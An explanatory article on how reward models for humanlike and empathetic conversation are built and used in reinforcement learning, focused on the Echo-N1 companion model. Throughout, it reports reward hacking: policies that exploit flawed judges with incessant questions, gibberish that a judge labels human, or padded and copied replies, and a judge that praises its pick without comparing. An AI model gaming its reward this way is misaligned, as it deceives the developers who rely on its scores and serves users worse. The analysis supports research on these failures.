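# Reward models for humanlike and empathetic conversation, and whether they can be trusted to drive reinforcement learning

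## How judgments of a conversation become a training signal

A reward model is a program, usually itself a language model, that scores a chat model's replies so that reinforcement learning can improve them. In reinforcement learning, the chat model, called the policy, writes a reply or a whole dialogue, called a rollout. The reward model gives the rollout a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that rollouts with high rewards become more likely.

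In mathematics, a few lines of code can supply the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for conversation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single practice run and a rest. The advice is much the same and neither reply is false. Many people would prefer the warm reply, but some would find it cloying, and there is no correct answer to check either reply against. A developer can only use an estimate of how people would judge them.

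One shortcut is to count the words a reply shares with what a person wrote at that point in the conversation. This works tolerably for translation. For chitchat, *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies in which the count had little or no correlation with human judgment, because many different replies would be acceptable.

### Rewards written by hand

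Researchers first tried to write down what makes a good conversation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) had two copies of a chat model talk to each other and rewarded each turn with a weighted sum of three quantities. A turn scored higher if a standard model was unlikely to answer it with one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and lower if it resembled the same speaker's previous turn. The third quantity, which had half the total weight, estimated coherence by measuring how well the turn and the preceding dialogue predicted each other.

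These crude rules worked better than one might expect. Human judges who compared five-turn dialogues preferred the trained model to its starting point 72% of the time and the starting point 12% of the time. For single replies, the figures were 40% and 36%. In some dialogues, the two speakers kept asking each other's name and age, because the penalty for repetition covered only consecutive turns. Li and colleagues acknowledged that no hand-written reward could cover what makes a conversation ideal, and that rewards from real people would be better.

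Researchers were still writing rewards by hand well after that. *Deep RL with Hierarchical Action Exploration for Dialogue Generation* (Cho, Takahashi and colleagues, 2023) subtracted 0.2 points for any reply under 5 tokens (words or pieces of words) and added 0.5 points for any reply of 15 or more. It also rewarded expressing surprise, asking questions and avoiding a list of dull replies. The average reply of the four chat models grew from about 10 tokens to between 13 and 15. Ten human raters also scored the trained models higher on empathy, in one case 1.4 against 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. That result is weak evidence of greater empathy, because the rating instructions tied a score of 0 to short replies and a score of 1 to replies with an emotional tone or a question, so the raters were partly checking for the same features that the models had been rewarded for.

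See and colleagues built chat models with an adjustable rate of question-asking and had crowdworkers talk to them. People found the model most engaging when about 66% of its turns contained a question, but rated it the best listener at about 49%. In the dataset's human conversations, the rate was 29%. A reward that increases with every question will push the model past all three rates. If the reward sets a target rate instead, someone still has to decide which quality to optimize, such as engagement or listening.

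Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, based part of the reward on the user's reaction rather than on the reply. They rewarded their chat models when users typed more, expressed positive sentiment or laughed (measured by counting each "ha"), and when the model itself asked a question. A policy that only maximised this reward asked a question every turn and filled every turn to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". A second policy, penalised for drifting away from ordinary language, stayed intelligible and became polite and cheerful. But the researchers found that the training increased the rewarded reactions without raising users' ratings of quality above those of the untrained model.

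Other researchers based the reward on examples of human conversation. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) trained a second model to tell human replies from machine replies and rewarded the chat model for passing as human. In *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots*, Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave a positive reward for the reply a person had actually made and a negative reward for replies drawn at random from elsewhere. Their review of the field found no clear best reward function for chatbots. Both designs can teach a model what human replies look like, but not which of two human replies people would rather receive.

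### Learning the reward from comparisons

In the method that became standard, a person reads a conversation with two candidate replies and marks the better one. Researchers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and train the policy to score well with that model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early application to language models, in which people chose among four candidates instead of two.

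Comparisons can reveal differences that separate ratings miss. When See and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate conversations one at a time on a four-point scale, models that used rarer, more specific words were not rated clearly more interesting. When raters compared the same conversations side by side with those of the less specific model, they judged three versions of the more specific model more interesting 84%, 76% and 56% of the time. One explanation the researchers offer is that interestingness is subjective, so one rater may give a 3 where another would give a 2.

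To get from choices to scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each reply has a score and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability of a preference:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probabilities to the choices people made. It does this by minimizing a loss, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, which the model had scored lower.

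Only the difference between two replies' scores affects how well they fit the data, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.0. A score of 2.0 on its own therefore does not mean that a reply is good.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explicitly assumes that there is one true reward function, which depends on the prompt and the reply but not on the person judging. This assumption matters a good deal for empathy. Suppose half of all users in a panic want the blunt reply and half want the warm one. The best-fitting scores for the two replies are then equal, and the scores don't show that each user had a clear preference. Developers can add a description of the user to the prompt, but then the comparisons have to come from people who judged with that user in mind.

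### Raising the score without losing the language

Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy to raise its score, minus a penalty for drift. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single reply it works like this:

reward = score − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

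The developers choose the value of β. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write some reply, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.23 points.

Lowering β greatly amplifies differences in score. In theory, the best policy under this penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(score/β). If two replies were equally likely at the start and score 2.0 and 1.0, this policy favours the first by about 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. It favours the first reply just as strongly if the one-point lead is the reward model's mistake.

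The penalty also protects variety, which researchers measure as entropy, or how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next words. Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same word. Jaques and colleagues show that the KL penalty splits into two parts, one that favours language to which the starting model assigns high probability and one that favours high entropy. They wanted the second part because dialogue models tend to repeat a handful of replies. A model trained for empathy could end up giving every user the same sympathetic sentence.

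### Kinds of judge

The reward model in the recipe above is a scalar reward model, which outputs one number and no reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* built one by adding a layer to a language model that turns the model's final internal representation into a score. A generative reward model instead writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, which the training program converts into a reward. For the anxious presenter, it might write that reply A dismisses the fear while reply B offers a step for tonight, and then choose B. This takes more computation but lets developers read the stated reasons, although a plausible reason may not be what produced the verdict.

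Judges also differ in how many replies they read at once. A pointwise judge scores one reply at a time, while a pairwise judge reads two and picks the better one. A Bradley-Terry reward model is pointwise even though it learns from pairs, because after training it scores each reply alone. Pairwise judging requires many comparisons when the policy writes many replies to the same message, since eight replies make 28 pairs. Developers can cut this to eight comparisons by comparing each reply with a fixed reference answer, but the reward then depends on how good that answer is. If all eight replies beat it, a win-or-lose verdict doesn't identify the best one.

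Finally, developers can train a judge on human choices, or they can prompt a general language model with a question such as "Which reply shows more empathy?". Prompting needs no training data, but the judgments then depend on the preferences the model already has. The common label "LLM-as-a-judge" blurs this difference, and Lambert uses it for all generative reward modelling. Results from one kind of judge are weak evidence about the other, whether a prompted judge fails or a trained judge succeeds on its own test set.

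### From scores to a changed policy

An algorithm still has to turn rewards into changes in the policy. A raw reward of 1.5 is little use for this, because it might be excellent for a hard message and poor for an easy one. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better or worse a reply scored than expected.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. PPO then makes the words of a reply more likely if its reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower. It also clips each update so that one lucky reply doesn't change the policy too much. With a limit of 20%, for example, making a word more than 1.2 times as likely as it was before the update brings no further gain. The KL penalty separately limits how far the policy moves from the starting model in total.

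Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, drops the value network. The policy writes a group of replies to the same message, and the group itself sets the expectation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four replies score 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge can hardly tell the replies apart and scores them 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00, the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a negligible difference in scores affect the policy as much as a large one. This is mostly harmless with an exact checker of mathematical answers, because any difference in its scores is real, but a gap of 0.02 from a judge of warmth may be noise.

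*AgentMath* (2025), a system for mathematical problems, follows DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in leaving out the KL penalty. It also adopts DAPO's "Clip-Higher", which raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely words can gain probability faster. Both changes encourage exploration. Leaving out the penalty is riskier when the reward comes from a learned judge, because the penalty keeps the policy near language that the judge can score sensibly.

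### Where the score and the quality part

Lambert describes the reward in this kind of training as at best a proxy for the real objective. Reward hacking happens when the policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors, without improving the quality the judge was built to measure. The chatbot that asked a question every turn is an example. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the measured reward still rises while the true quality falls. Developers cannot detect this from the reward curve alone, so they need a separate measure, such as fresh human ratings. Researchers have described mathematically how the gap between measured reward and true quality grows as training continues.

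Anyone can read a hand-written rule and guess how a policy will exploit it. A learned judge's errors are harder to list in advance, and training pushes the policy towards any that raise its reward. Developers training a model for humanlike or empathetic conversation therefore have to ask whether the judge needs to consider only the reply, or also the earlier conversation, the particular user and reasons for a preference. Echo-N1, a training project with one judge for humanlikeness and another for empathy, is one attempt at an answer. Developers also have to ask how the policy will behave where the judge is wrong, and whether anyone would notice before the model reached its users.

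## Teaching a judge to tell human replies from machine replies

Echo-N1 is a Chinese-language companion, a chat model that people talk to more for company than for information. NatureSelect, a start-up, built it on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B and described it in late November 2025. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Echo-N1* that they trained it with two judges. One scored empathy in conversations where the user needed support. The other scored everyday chat for humanlikeness, meaning how much a reply reads as if a person had written it in that conversation.

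The humanlikeness reward has only two values:

reward = 1 if P(human | text) > P(machine | text), otherwise 0

The text is what the judge reads, and the probabilities are the ones it assigns. The judge is a generative model that writes a verdict, and the reward depends only on the verdict's label, so a reply that barely passes gets the same reward as one that nobody would suspect came from a machine. Suppose an algorithm such as GRPO compares eight replies to the same message. If six pass, each of those gets an advantage of 0.58 and each of the two failures gets −1.73. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing about which reply was the most natural.

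### A general model as the judge

Zhang and colleagues first tried prompting an existing general model. They told it that it was an expert in spotting AI text that imitates human speech, and gave it five things to check, including whether the sentences connected, whether emotional words fit the context and whether the tone shifted abruptly. The prompt described human text as coherent and fluent, and AI text as stiff, formulaic and prone to breaks in logic. The model had to answer "Human" or "AI" and give a confidence from 0 to 100.

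When the researchers trained the policy against a judge of this kind, the reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange text. In one passage, which they print in translation, the policy begins by asking "Secular morality?" twice and dismisses such morality as a shackle. It also praises the reader as free, brave, loved, a hero and a light. By the end it no longer writes sentences and just repeats "you, you, you".

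Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, labelled this passage human with a confidence of 95. Its explanation mentioned the fragments at the end, which the prompt had listed as a warning sign, but treated them as evidence of a person overcome by feeling, reasoning that AI writing is usually too neat to break into fragments. A judge that reasons this way can count almost any defect in a reply's favour, and a policy can easily produce defects.

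The prompt may be partly to blame. People who chat by text often send fragments and change the subject without warning, while current language models rarely lose track of the conversation. A judge that applied the prompt's criteria faithfully would therefore mistake much ordinary human chat for AI, and fluent AI text for human. Zhang and colleagues call their effort on the prompt "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and they don't report comparing different prompts.

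### What the trained judge learned from

The researchers kept the policy's strange outputs as a test set of hard negatives, bad replies that judges tend to mistake for good ones. Then they trained their own humanlikeness judge in two versions. The context-free version reads only the reply. The context-aware version also reads the history, meaning the user's messages and the companion's replies from earlier rounds:

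context-free reward = 1 if P(human | reply) > P(machine | reply), otherwise 0

context-aware reward = 1 if P(human | reply, history) > P(machine | reply, history), otherwise 0

As printed in the paper, the history stops at the previous round, so it leaves out the message that the reply answers. This is probably a notation error, because one kind of training data works by changing that message.

The context-free judge's formula leaves out what the user said, so a reply that passes once should pass in any conversation. For example, "haha same, I'm so tired today" might earn the full reward whether the user had just reported a promotion or a death in the family.

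The training data combined three kinds of example. One was isolated utterances, where the judge must learn from wording and rhythm without any conversational context. Text is labeled human or machine according to whether an annotator or a model wrote it. The human utterances came from pairs of annotators who chatted with each other over four or five days, while the machine examples drew on simulated conversations between language models. Curators had corrected typos and removed verbal tics in the human dialogues and rewritten robotic phrases in the simulated ones. The judge probably learned from these edited versions, because it drew on the same corpus as the policy's earlier fine-tuning. If so, it didn't see some of the easiest giveaways, but it also didn't see some of the habits of real typing.

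For the next kind of example, the researchers took human dialogues and replaced the last reply in some of them with one from a language model. The earlier turns are human in every case, so the judge cannot use them alone to tell who wrote the last reply. Zhang and colleagues wanted these examples to make the judge check whether a reply fits the conversation, because training without context had produced replies that sounded human but didn't make sense in context. Replacement alone probably doesn't achieve this, because a language model's reply usually fits the conversation, and a judge could still sort most of these examples by style.

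Swapping user turns deals with that problem. The researchers exchanged the final user messages of two dialogues and left the replies unchanged, so each reply follows a message it wasn't written to answer. Only a judge that reads the message can notice the mismatch. The paper doesn't give the label for these examples. They would teach coherence only if misplaced human replies were labeled as machine replies. The judge would then be learning whether a person would have written this reply here, which is more useful for a companion than learning who wrote it.

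### How the judges scored

Zhang and colleagues tested both trained judges against three leading general models and Qwen3-8B, a small general model without this training:

| Judge | Test set | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, context-free | 90.83% | 90.6% |
| Trained judge, context-aware | 89.45% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.72% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 43.66% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 43.28% | 50% |
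| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.13% | 12.5% |

The paper doesn't say what share of the test set was human. If it was half, guessing would score 50%, and none of the general models did clearly better than that. The trained judges were right about nine times in ten, but they had learned from conversations of the same kind. Their result therefore shows mainly that they could tell NatureSelect's annotators from the models NatureSelect used, and is weaker evidence that they could recognise human chat in general.

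The general models scored low on the hard negatives partly because the researchers had collected texts that a prompted general model misclassified, so other prompted models were likely to do badly too. All of the texts also seem to be machine-written, so a judge that always answered "machine" would score 100%. The paper describes the hard negatives as trivial for people but gives no human score. It also doesn't give the size of the set, but all six percentages are consistent with 96 passages. If that is the size, the context-aware judge got 30 right, effectively the same as Claude's 31, while the context-free judge got 87.

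### The judge that scored better trained the worse model

When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy against the context-free judge, they saw severe reward hacking, with replies that sounded natural but ignored logic. They call the context-aware judge the only viable option for reinforcement learning, although the two trained judges score almost the same on the test set and the context-free judge scores far higher on the hard negatives. A developer who saw only the table would choose the context-free judge.

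Half of this is easy to explain, because the hard negatives record how a policy beat a prompted general model. A policy beats the context-free judge with natural replies to the wrong message, and the hard negatives probably include few or none of those. The score of 90.6% is therefore little evidence about the weakness that mattered in training. The researchers give a similar explanation, that a judge without context overemphasises surface expression and misses the logic of the conversation.

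They do not explain why the context-aware judge did so badly on the hard negatives, where even the untrained Qwen3-8B scored higher. The hard negatives may have come without any conversation history, as the printed example does. A judge that had learned to detect machine replies by their poor fit with a conversation would then have had nothing to compare them with. The 31.3% would be mostly a product of the test, and a poor guide to how the judge performs during reinforcement learning, where there is always a history. This explanation is not fully convincing, though, because the judge's training data also included isolated utterances.

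The other possibility is that the context-aware judge really does accept overwrought, repetitive text. That would be more worrying, because a policy that started writing in the "you, you, you" style would earn the reward about two times in three. The policy may never have adopted that style during training, either because the empathy judge or the limits on each update prevented it, or by luck. Placing the same hard negatives at the end of real conversations and running both judges again would help show which explanation is right, but the paper reports no such test. It also gives no reward curves or human ratings comparing the two versions, so the case for the context-aware judge rests on the researchers' description of what they saw.

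### Learning from real replies without a judge

Training against a judge may be the wrong approach. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) compared it with training directly on what people said. They used DailyDialog, a dataset of short written dialogues about everyday life, and split 11,118 dialogues at every turn to get 76,052 examples, each pairing the conversation so far with the real next reply. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in four ways, varying the reward and whether the model wrote out thoughts before replying.

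The judge was another copy of the same small model, and its task was different from that of Echo-N1's judge. It compared the policy's reply with the real one and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one point for preserving the information. So it had a correct answer in front of it, which should have made its job easier. The reward climbed to about 1.4 out of 2 without thinking and about 1.8 with it. Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which:

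| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no thinking | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with thinking | −10.2 | 0% |
| Real replies, no thinking | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with thinking | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The middle column measures the probability each model assigned to people's real replies. If these are averages per token, as the researchers' mention of perplexity suggests, the untrained model typically gave each real token a probability of about 2.8%. The best model gave it about 29%, and the model trained against the judge with thinking gave it about 0.004%. This measure favours models trained on real replies, so the human comparisons are stronger evidence, and neither judge-trained model won any of those.

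The policy found several ways to get higher scores from the judge. It wrote implausibly long monologues, restated details both speakers already knew and asked needless clarifying questions. Sometimes it copied recent turns word for word, or put alternative replies in parentheses, presumably so that one would match. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some simpler hacks with filters and added a reward based on length, but this led to other hacks. The model that could think before replying got higher rewards and drifted further from human speech.

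All of these hacks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that the researchers didn't use in training because of its cost and rate limits. That is some reason to prefer a stronger judge. But the policy had developed these hacks against the small judge, so we can't tell from this result what it would have found after thousands of attempts to get high scores from Opus. Echo-N1's hard negatives have the same limitation.

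Even Opus was a mediocre judge of style and of the intention behind a reply, the qualities closest to humanlikeness. On 50 human-annotated examples, its scores for these correlated with human scores at only 0.35 and 0.34. The correlations for meaning and information were above 0.5, so Gandhi and colleagues kept those two and dropped style and intention. Their experiment therefore tested a weak judge of content rather than a judge of humanlikeness, which makes it an imperfect comparison with Echo-N1.

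The judge-free alternative raises the probability that the model assigns to the real reply. Without thinking, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With thinking, there is a complication, because the model samples its thoughts as discrete words and the usual gradient calculation cannot pass through them. Gandhi and colleagues treat the thought z as a hidden step between the conversation x and the real reply y, and maximise

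average over sampled thoughts z of ln P(y | x, z)

This average is a lower bound on the quantity the method aims to raise, ln P(y | x), the overall log-probability of the real reply. For each conversation, the model samples 16 thoughts. Training makes the real reply more likely after each of them. It also makes a thought more likely if the real reply was more probable after it than after the group's average thought. Thinking therefore earns reward only when it helps predict what a person said. Training never scores the model's own replies, so long or flattering ones gain nothing.

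In one dialogue, a child is ill and the mother speaks next. The model trained without thinking suggested that the child should perhaps go to the doctor. The model trained with thinking offered to call the doctor and stay home with the child. This example illustrates a difference between the two methods, but their win rates of 47.25% and 49.75% are too close to separate them on 100 replies. Both are near 50%, which would mean that annotators had no overall preference between the model and the person.

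For a companion, the drawback is that this objective rewards only imitation. It needs a recorded human reply for every training example, and it treats that reply as the target even if the person was distracted or unkind. A judge can in principle prefer a reply better than anything in the data. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) combines the two ideas for models that imitate particular users. A judge sees the model's reply beside the real person's and rates which one the human wrote, from 1 (clearly the real one) to 7 (clearly the model's). The reward is

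reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6

A rating of 4 earns 0.5, and any rating of 5 or above earns 0.67. The reward is capped because a reply that seems much more human than a human's is probably exploiting the judge. The "you, you, you" passage would have earned nothing extra for its 95% confidence. Echo-N1's reward has no such reference point, but it has only two values, so extra confidence earns nothing there either.

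### Newer models as judges

Evidence from 2026 suggests that Zhang and colleagues went too far, at least for long texts, in concluding that general models are inherently flawed as judges of humanlikeness. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models a simple prompt asking who had written a document's prose. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as the specialised detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

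The documents, such as essays, stories and news, averaged 751 words. A chat reply may have only ten, which gives a judge far less evidence. Desai and colleagues also found that in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as a sign that the text predated language models. But when they changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on prose changed, no more than when they ran the prompt again. The dates seem to have had little to do with its verdicts, which is a reason for caution about judges' explanations.

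The results are more mixed in conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested how well nine models could tell humans from machines in spoken dialogues. The models scored 45.27% on average, while people scored 72.84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 62.79%. Several weaker models labelled most dialogues as human, the same mistake Gemini made with Echo-N1's hard negatives.

The closest match to text chat is a set of 557 pairs of dialogues from an earlier Turing test. In each pair, a person questions another person in one dialogue and an AI in the other, and the judge has to pick the human. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (*Inverse Turing Bench*, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.92% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.94%, compared with 54.58% for the people who had held the conversations. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on the statistics of word choice, reached 89.41%. Newer models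 generally did better than older ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63.20% to 58.35% when it reasoned longest.

*HAL* (2026) had a language model judge the same 557 pairs and give reasons, and collected 2,735 statements about what makes a conversation seem human, many of them redundant. It aimed to make chat models more humanlike, using the Turing test as an admittedly imperfect proxy.

The headline scores in *Inverse Turing Bench* probably overstate how well the judges would work as rewards. Choosing between two dialogues is easier than classifying one, and GPTZero's accuracy was only 77.38% when it had to classify dialogues one at a time, as Echo-N1's judge does with replies. The judges were also newer than the AI systems they had to spot, which included GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s. And the human questioners were trying to expose the AI, which ordinary users of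 an AI companion don't do.

The language models' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was told to play a character, an introverted, nerdy college student steeped in internet culture. The two strongest judges among them did only slightly better than chance, with Opus 4.6 falling from 95.80% to 59.04% and GPT-5.5 from 93.36% to 57.56%. People's accuracy fell from 68.53% to 39.85%, so they mistook the AI for the human more often than not. GPTZero's accuracy held steady, but Hager and colleagues did not test it against a model trained to evade it. The language models' drop matters for a companion like Echo-N1 because it plays a character in every conversation.

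## Building a judge of empathy for a particular user

The humanlikeness judge is trained to predict a fact, whether a person or a machine wrote each reply, but there is no comparable fact about whether a reply is empathetic. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reply that feels natural to an expressive user may feel intrusive to an avoidant one, and that the same person's needs change with their health, mood and recent events. A judge that learned what people like on average would therefore be wrong about many individual users.

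Zhang and colleagues have a language model infer a user's current needs from recent conversation, rather than asking the user or having annotators decide. They think people often misjudge their own emotional needs. For example, a user might claim to like warm, effusive replies but, under heavy stress, be better served by a calm assistant with practical suggestions. They also worry that annotators would drift towards the replies they would like to receive themselves. Both worries are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either, and a language model can also be biased towards one kind of comfort.

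*EMPA* (2026) deals with the annotators' bias differently. In a small pilot, annotators studied a card describing a persona's main concern, traits and state of mind, then rated in character whether they would feel understood and supported. These ratings were still guesses about the persona, but they were made by people who can feel understood themselves.

### From a conversation to a verdict

Echo-N1's empathy judge is generative and pairwise. It reads the conversation and two candidate replies. It first infers a profile of the user and a list of what that user would welcome or resent, each in at most 100 words. It then assesses how well each reply fits the profile, grades both from 1 to 5 and names the better one.

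The prompt also gives the judge three principles that apply to every user. Cognitive empathy means recognising the user's efforts and point of view as well as their emotion. Emotional empathy means sincere warmth, even when the user is angry with the AI. Motivational empathy means supporting users without pushing them towards self-improvement or a particular goal. The grading is severe. A reply with the right intention but a specific flaw gets at most 3, and the prompt describes a 5 as almost impossible to achieve.

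In the paper's worked example, a student preparing for a postgraduate entrance exam writes that all the memorising is making them break down. The only other fact given about the student is their personality type, INTJ. Reply A says the exam is tough and so much memorising must be overwhelming, then asks whether the student is still memorising. Reply B says just hearing about it causes a headache, calls the cramming torture and offers to find some instrumental music.

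The judge gave A a 3 and B a 5, on the grounds that the student needed someone to recognise how painful the memorising itself was and did not want a solution. On this reading, B recognises that pain with the word "torture", while A's question turns the student's attention back to the task.

Many people would probably prefer B too, but the judge's reasoning is weak. A's question could equally invite the student to keep talking. B also proposes something to do, though the judge treats this as offering a pause. The profile adds almost nothing to the student's message, and no step of the argument depends on the student being an INTJ. Zhang and colleagues' own stressed user, who wants practical guidance, might have preferred help with a study plan. The principle about motivation counts against such a reply for every user, so the prompt partly brings back a general standard of empathy.

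Two details of the printed example are odd. Reply A is labeled "Inquiry" and reply B "Sympathy", which gives a judge of empathy a strong hint. The judge also sets out to "reconstruct" its analysis according to a "new guiding strategy", but the prompt contains no such strategy. The phrase may be left over from training examples in which a model had rewritten an analysis to follow instructions. If so, the judge partly learned to argue for a view of the user that it was given, rather than to form one itself.

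### Where the training pairs came from

Zhang and colleagues started with a large set of dialogues from human annotators. A language model removed noisy or irrelevant conversations and, from the rest, picked out those in which the user needed empathy. The researchers added a separate filter for sexual content, because such conversations can look like requests for empathy.

They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they preferred to GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this job, to analyse each conversation. It described the user's situation, listed the approaches the user would welcome and the boundaries a reply should respect, and wrote guidelines for an ideal reply. It also wrote five replies, graded from 1 to 5, with a reason for each grade.

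The annotator who had originally worked on the conversation checked the results, which was the only point in the pipeline where a person close to the conversation could overrule Gemini. In the dialogues between paired annotators, the annotator may even have been the user whose needs Gemini was describing, which would address much of the worry about outsiders. But the annotator was reviewing a finished analysis with grades attached, and it is easy to accept a plausible grade without questioning it. The paper doesn't report how often annotators disagreed.

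Next, Gemini rewrote the weaker replies into "golden" versions meant to serve as models. When it also rewrote replies graded 4 or 5, it often changed too much, and some lost enough coherence or warmth to drop to a 3. Zhang and colleagues therefore had it rewrite only replies graded 3 or lower. Each training example pairs a golden reply with one of the lower-graded replies. Zhang and colleagues mention the annotator's check only before the rewriting, so it is unclear whether anyone approved the golden replies that the judge learned to prefer.

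Gemini apparently wrote both replies in every pair, which probably made the judge's task easier than it sounds. A reply that a capable model has graded 1 is likely to be obviously bad, for instance because it is defensive or abandons the user, so a judge can learn to reject it without knowing much about the user. The preferred replies were also typically longer, as the researchers later acknowledged, so the judge could also have picked them by length.

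### Two stages of training

The researchers first trained a small judge, mainly to produce examples for a larger one. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on an initial set of examples and improved it with DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier. Then they sampled many of its analyses and threw out those with a wrong verdict or faulty logic. After some human review and light correction by AI, they used the rest to train a judge based on Qwen3-32B.

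An 8B model that reasons well only once in ten attempts can still supply good examples this way if the filter selects them, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that the filtered data can surpass what the small model produces by itself is believable. The 32B judge then had its own round of reinforcement learning with DAPO, using a prompt that encouraged it to question its first conclusion before giving a verdict.

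The researchers also controlled for position bias, since a model that compares two replies may favour whichever comes first. They gave the judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted an answer as correct only if it chose the right reply both times. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first reply scores zero, and one that picks at random scores 25% on average.

### Rewarding the judge and rewarding the chat model

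Reinforcement learning happens twice in this project, once to train the judge and once to train the chat model, and the two rewards are different. The judge's reward multiplies a score for its reasoning by the correctness of its verdict:

judge's reward = reasoning score × (1 if it picks the better reply, otherwise 0)

The reasoning score runs from 0 to 1, depending on the share of key reasoning steps the analysis covers and whether it follows the required format. The judge's reward is this score multiplied by 1 if its verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong, so an analysis that scores 0.75 for reasoning earns either 0.75 or nothing. If the two parts were added instead, a well-written analysis with the wrong verdict would still earn some reward.

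The chat model's reward depends only on the finished judge's verdict:

chat model's reward = 1 if the judge prefers its reply to the reference answer, otherwise 0

The paper's notation blurs this distinction. The letter r stands for the reference answer in one equation and the judge's reasoning in the next. The formula for the chat model's total reward then reuses the symbol for the judge's multiplied reward. Taken literally, the formula would give the chat model more reward when the judge reasons better, which makes little sense. According to the paper's clearer description in words, the chat model gets +1 only when its reply beats the reference.

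### What the reasoning term adds

To test the reasoning term, Zhang and colleagues trained another version with the reasoning score fixed at 1, so that only the verdict counted. Its reward quickly levelled off, and its accuracy on held-out examples then fell. The version with the reasoning term kept improving steadily. They also read some of the outputs and found that, without the term, "the policy" (probably the judge, which was the model being trained at that point) relied on stylistic tricks and fragile logic. The paper shows only one curve for each version, so part of the gap could be due to chance.

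Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, provide better evidence in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They also multiplied a reasoning score by the correctness of the verdict. The reasoning score measured the share of human experts' reasons that also appeared in the judge's list. The untrained judge recovered about 25% of them. Training on verdicts alone lowered this to 21%, while training with the reasoning score raised it to 37%. Both trained judges earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts, so a developer who checked only verdicts wouldn't have noticed the difference.

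The verdict-only judge seems to have learned to pick a winner and then praise it. The share of its reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the reasoning term, that share fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues also used each judge to train a chat model. On a creative-writing benchmark, the model trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62%, and the one trained with the reasoning term scored 69%. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the judge started giving verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

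*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) helps explain why correct verdicts are weak evidence of good judgment. Models that compare two replies often pick the right one with a flawed critique, but they rarely reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, while a choice between two replies has only one, so even a worthless argument leads to the right verdict about half the time.

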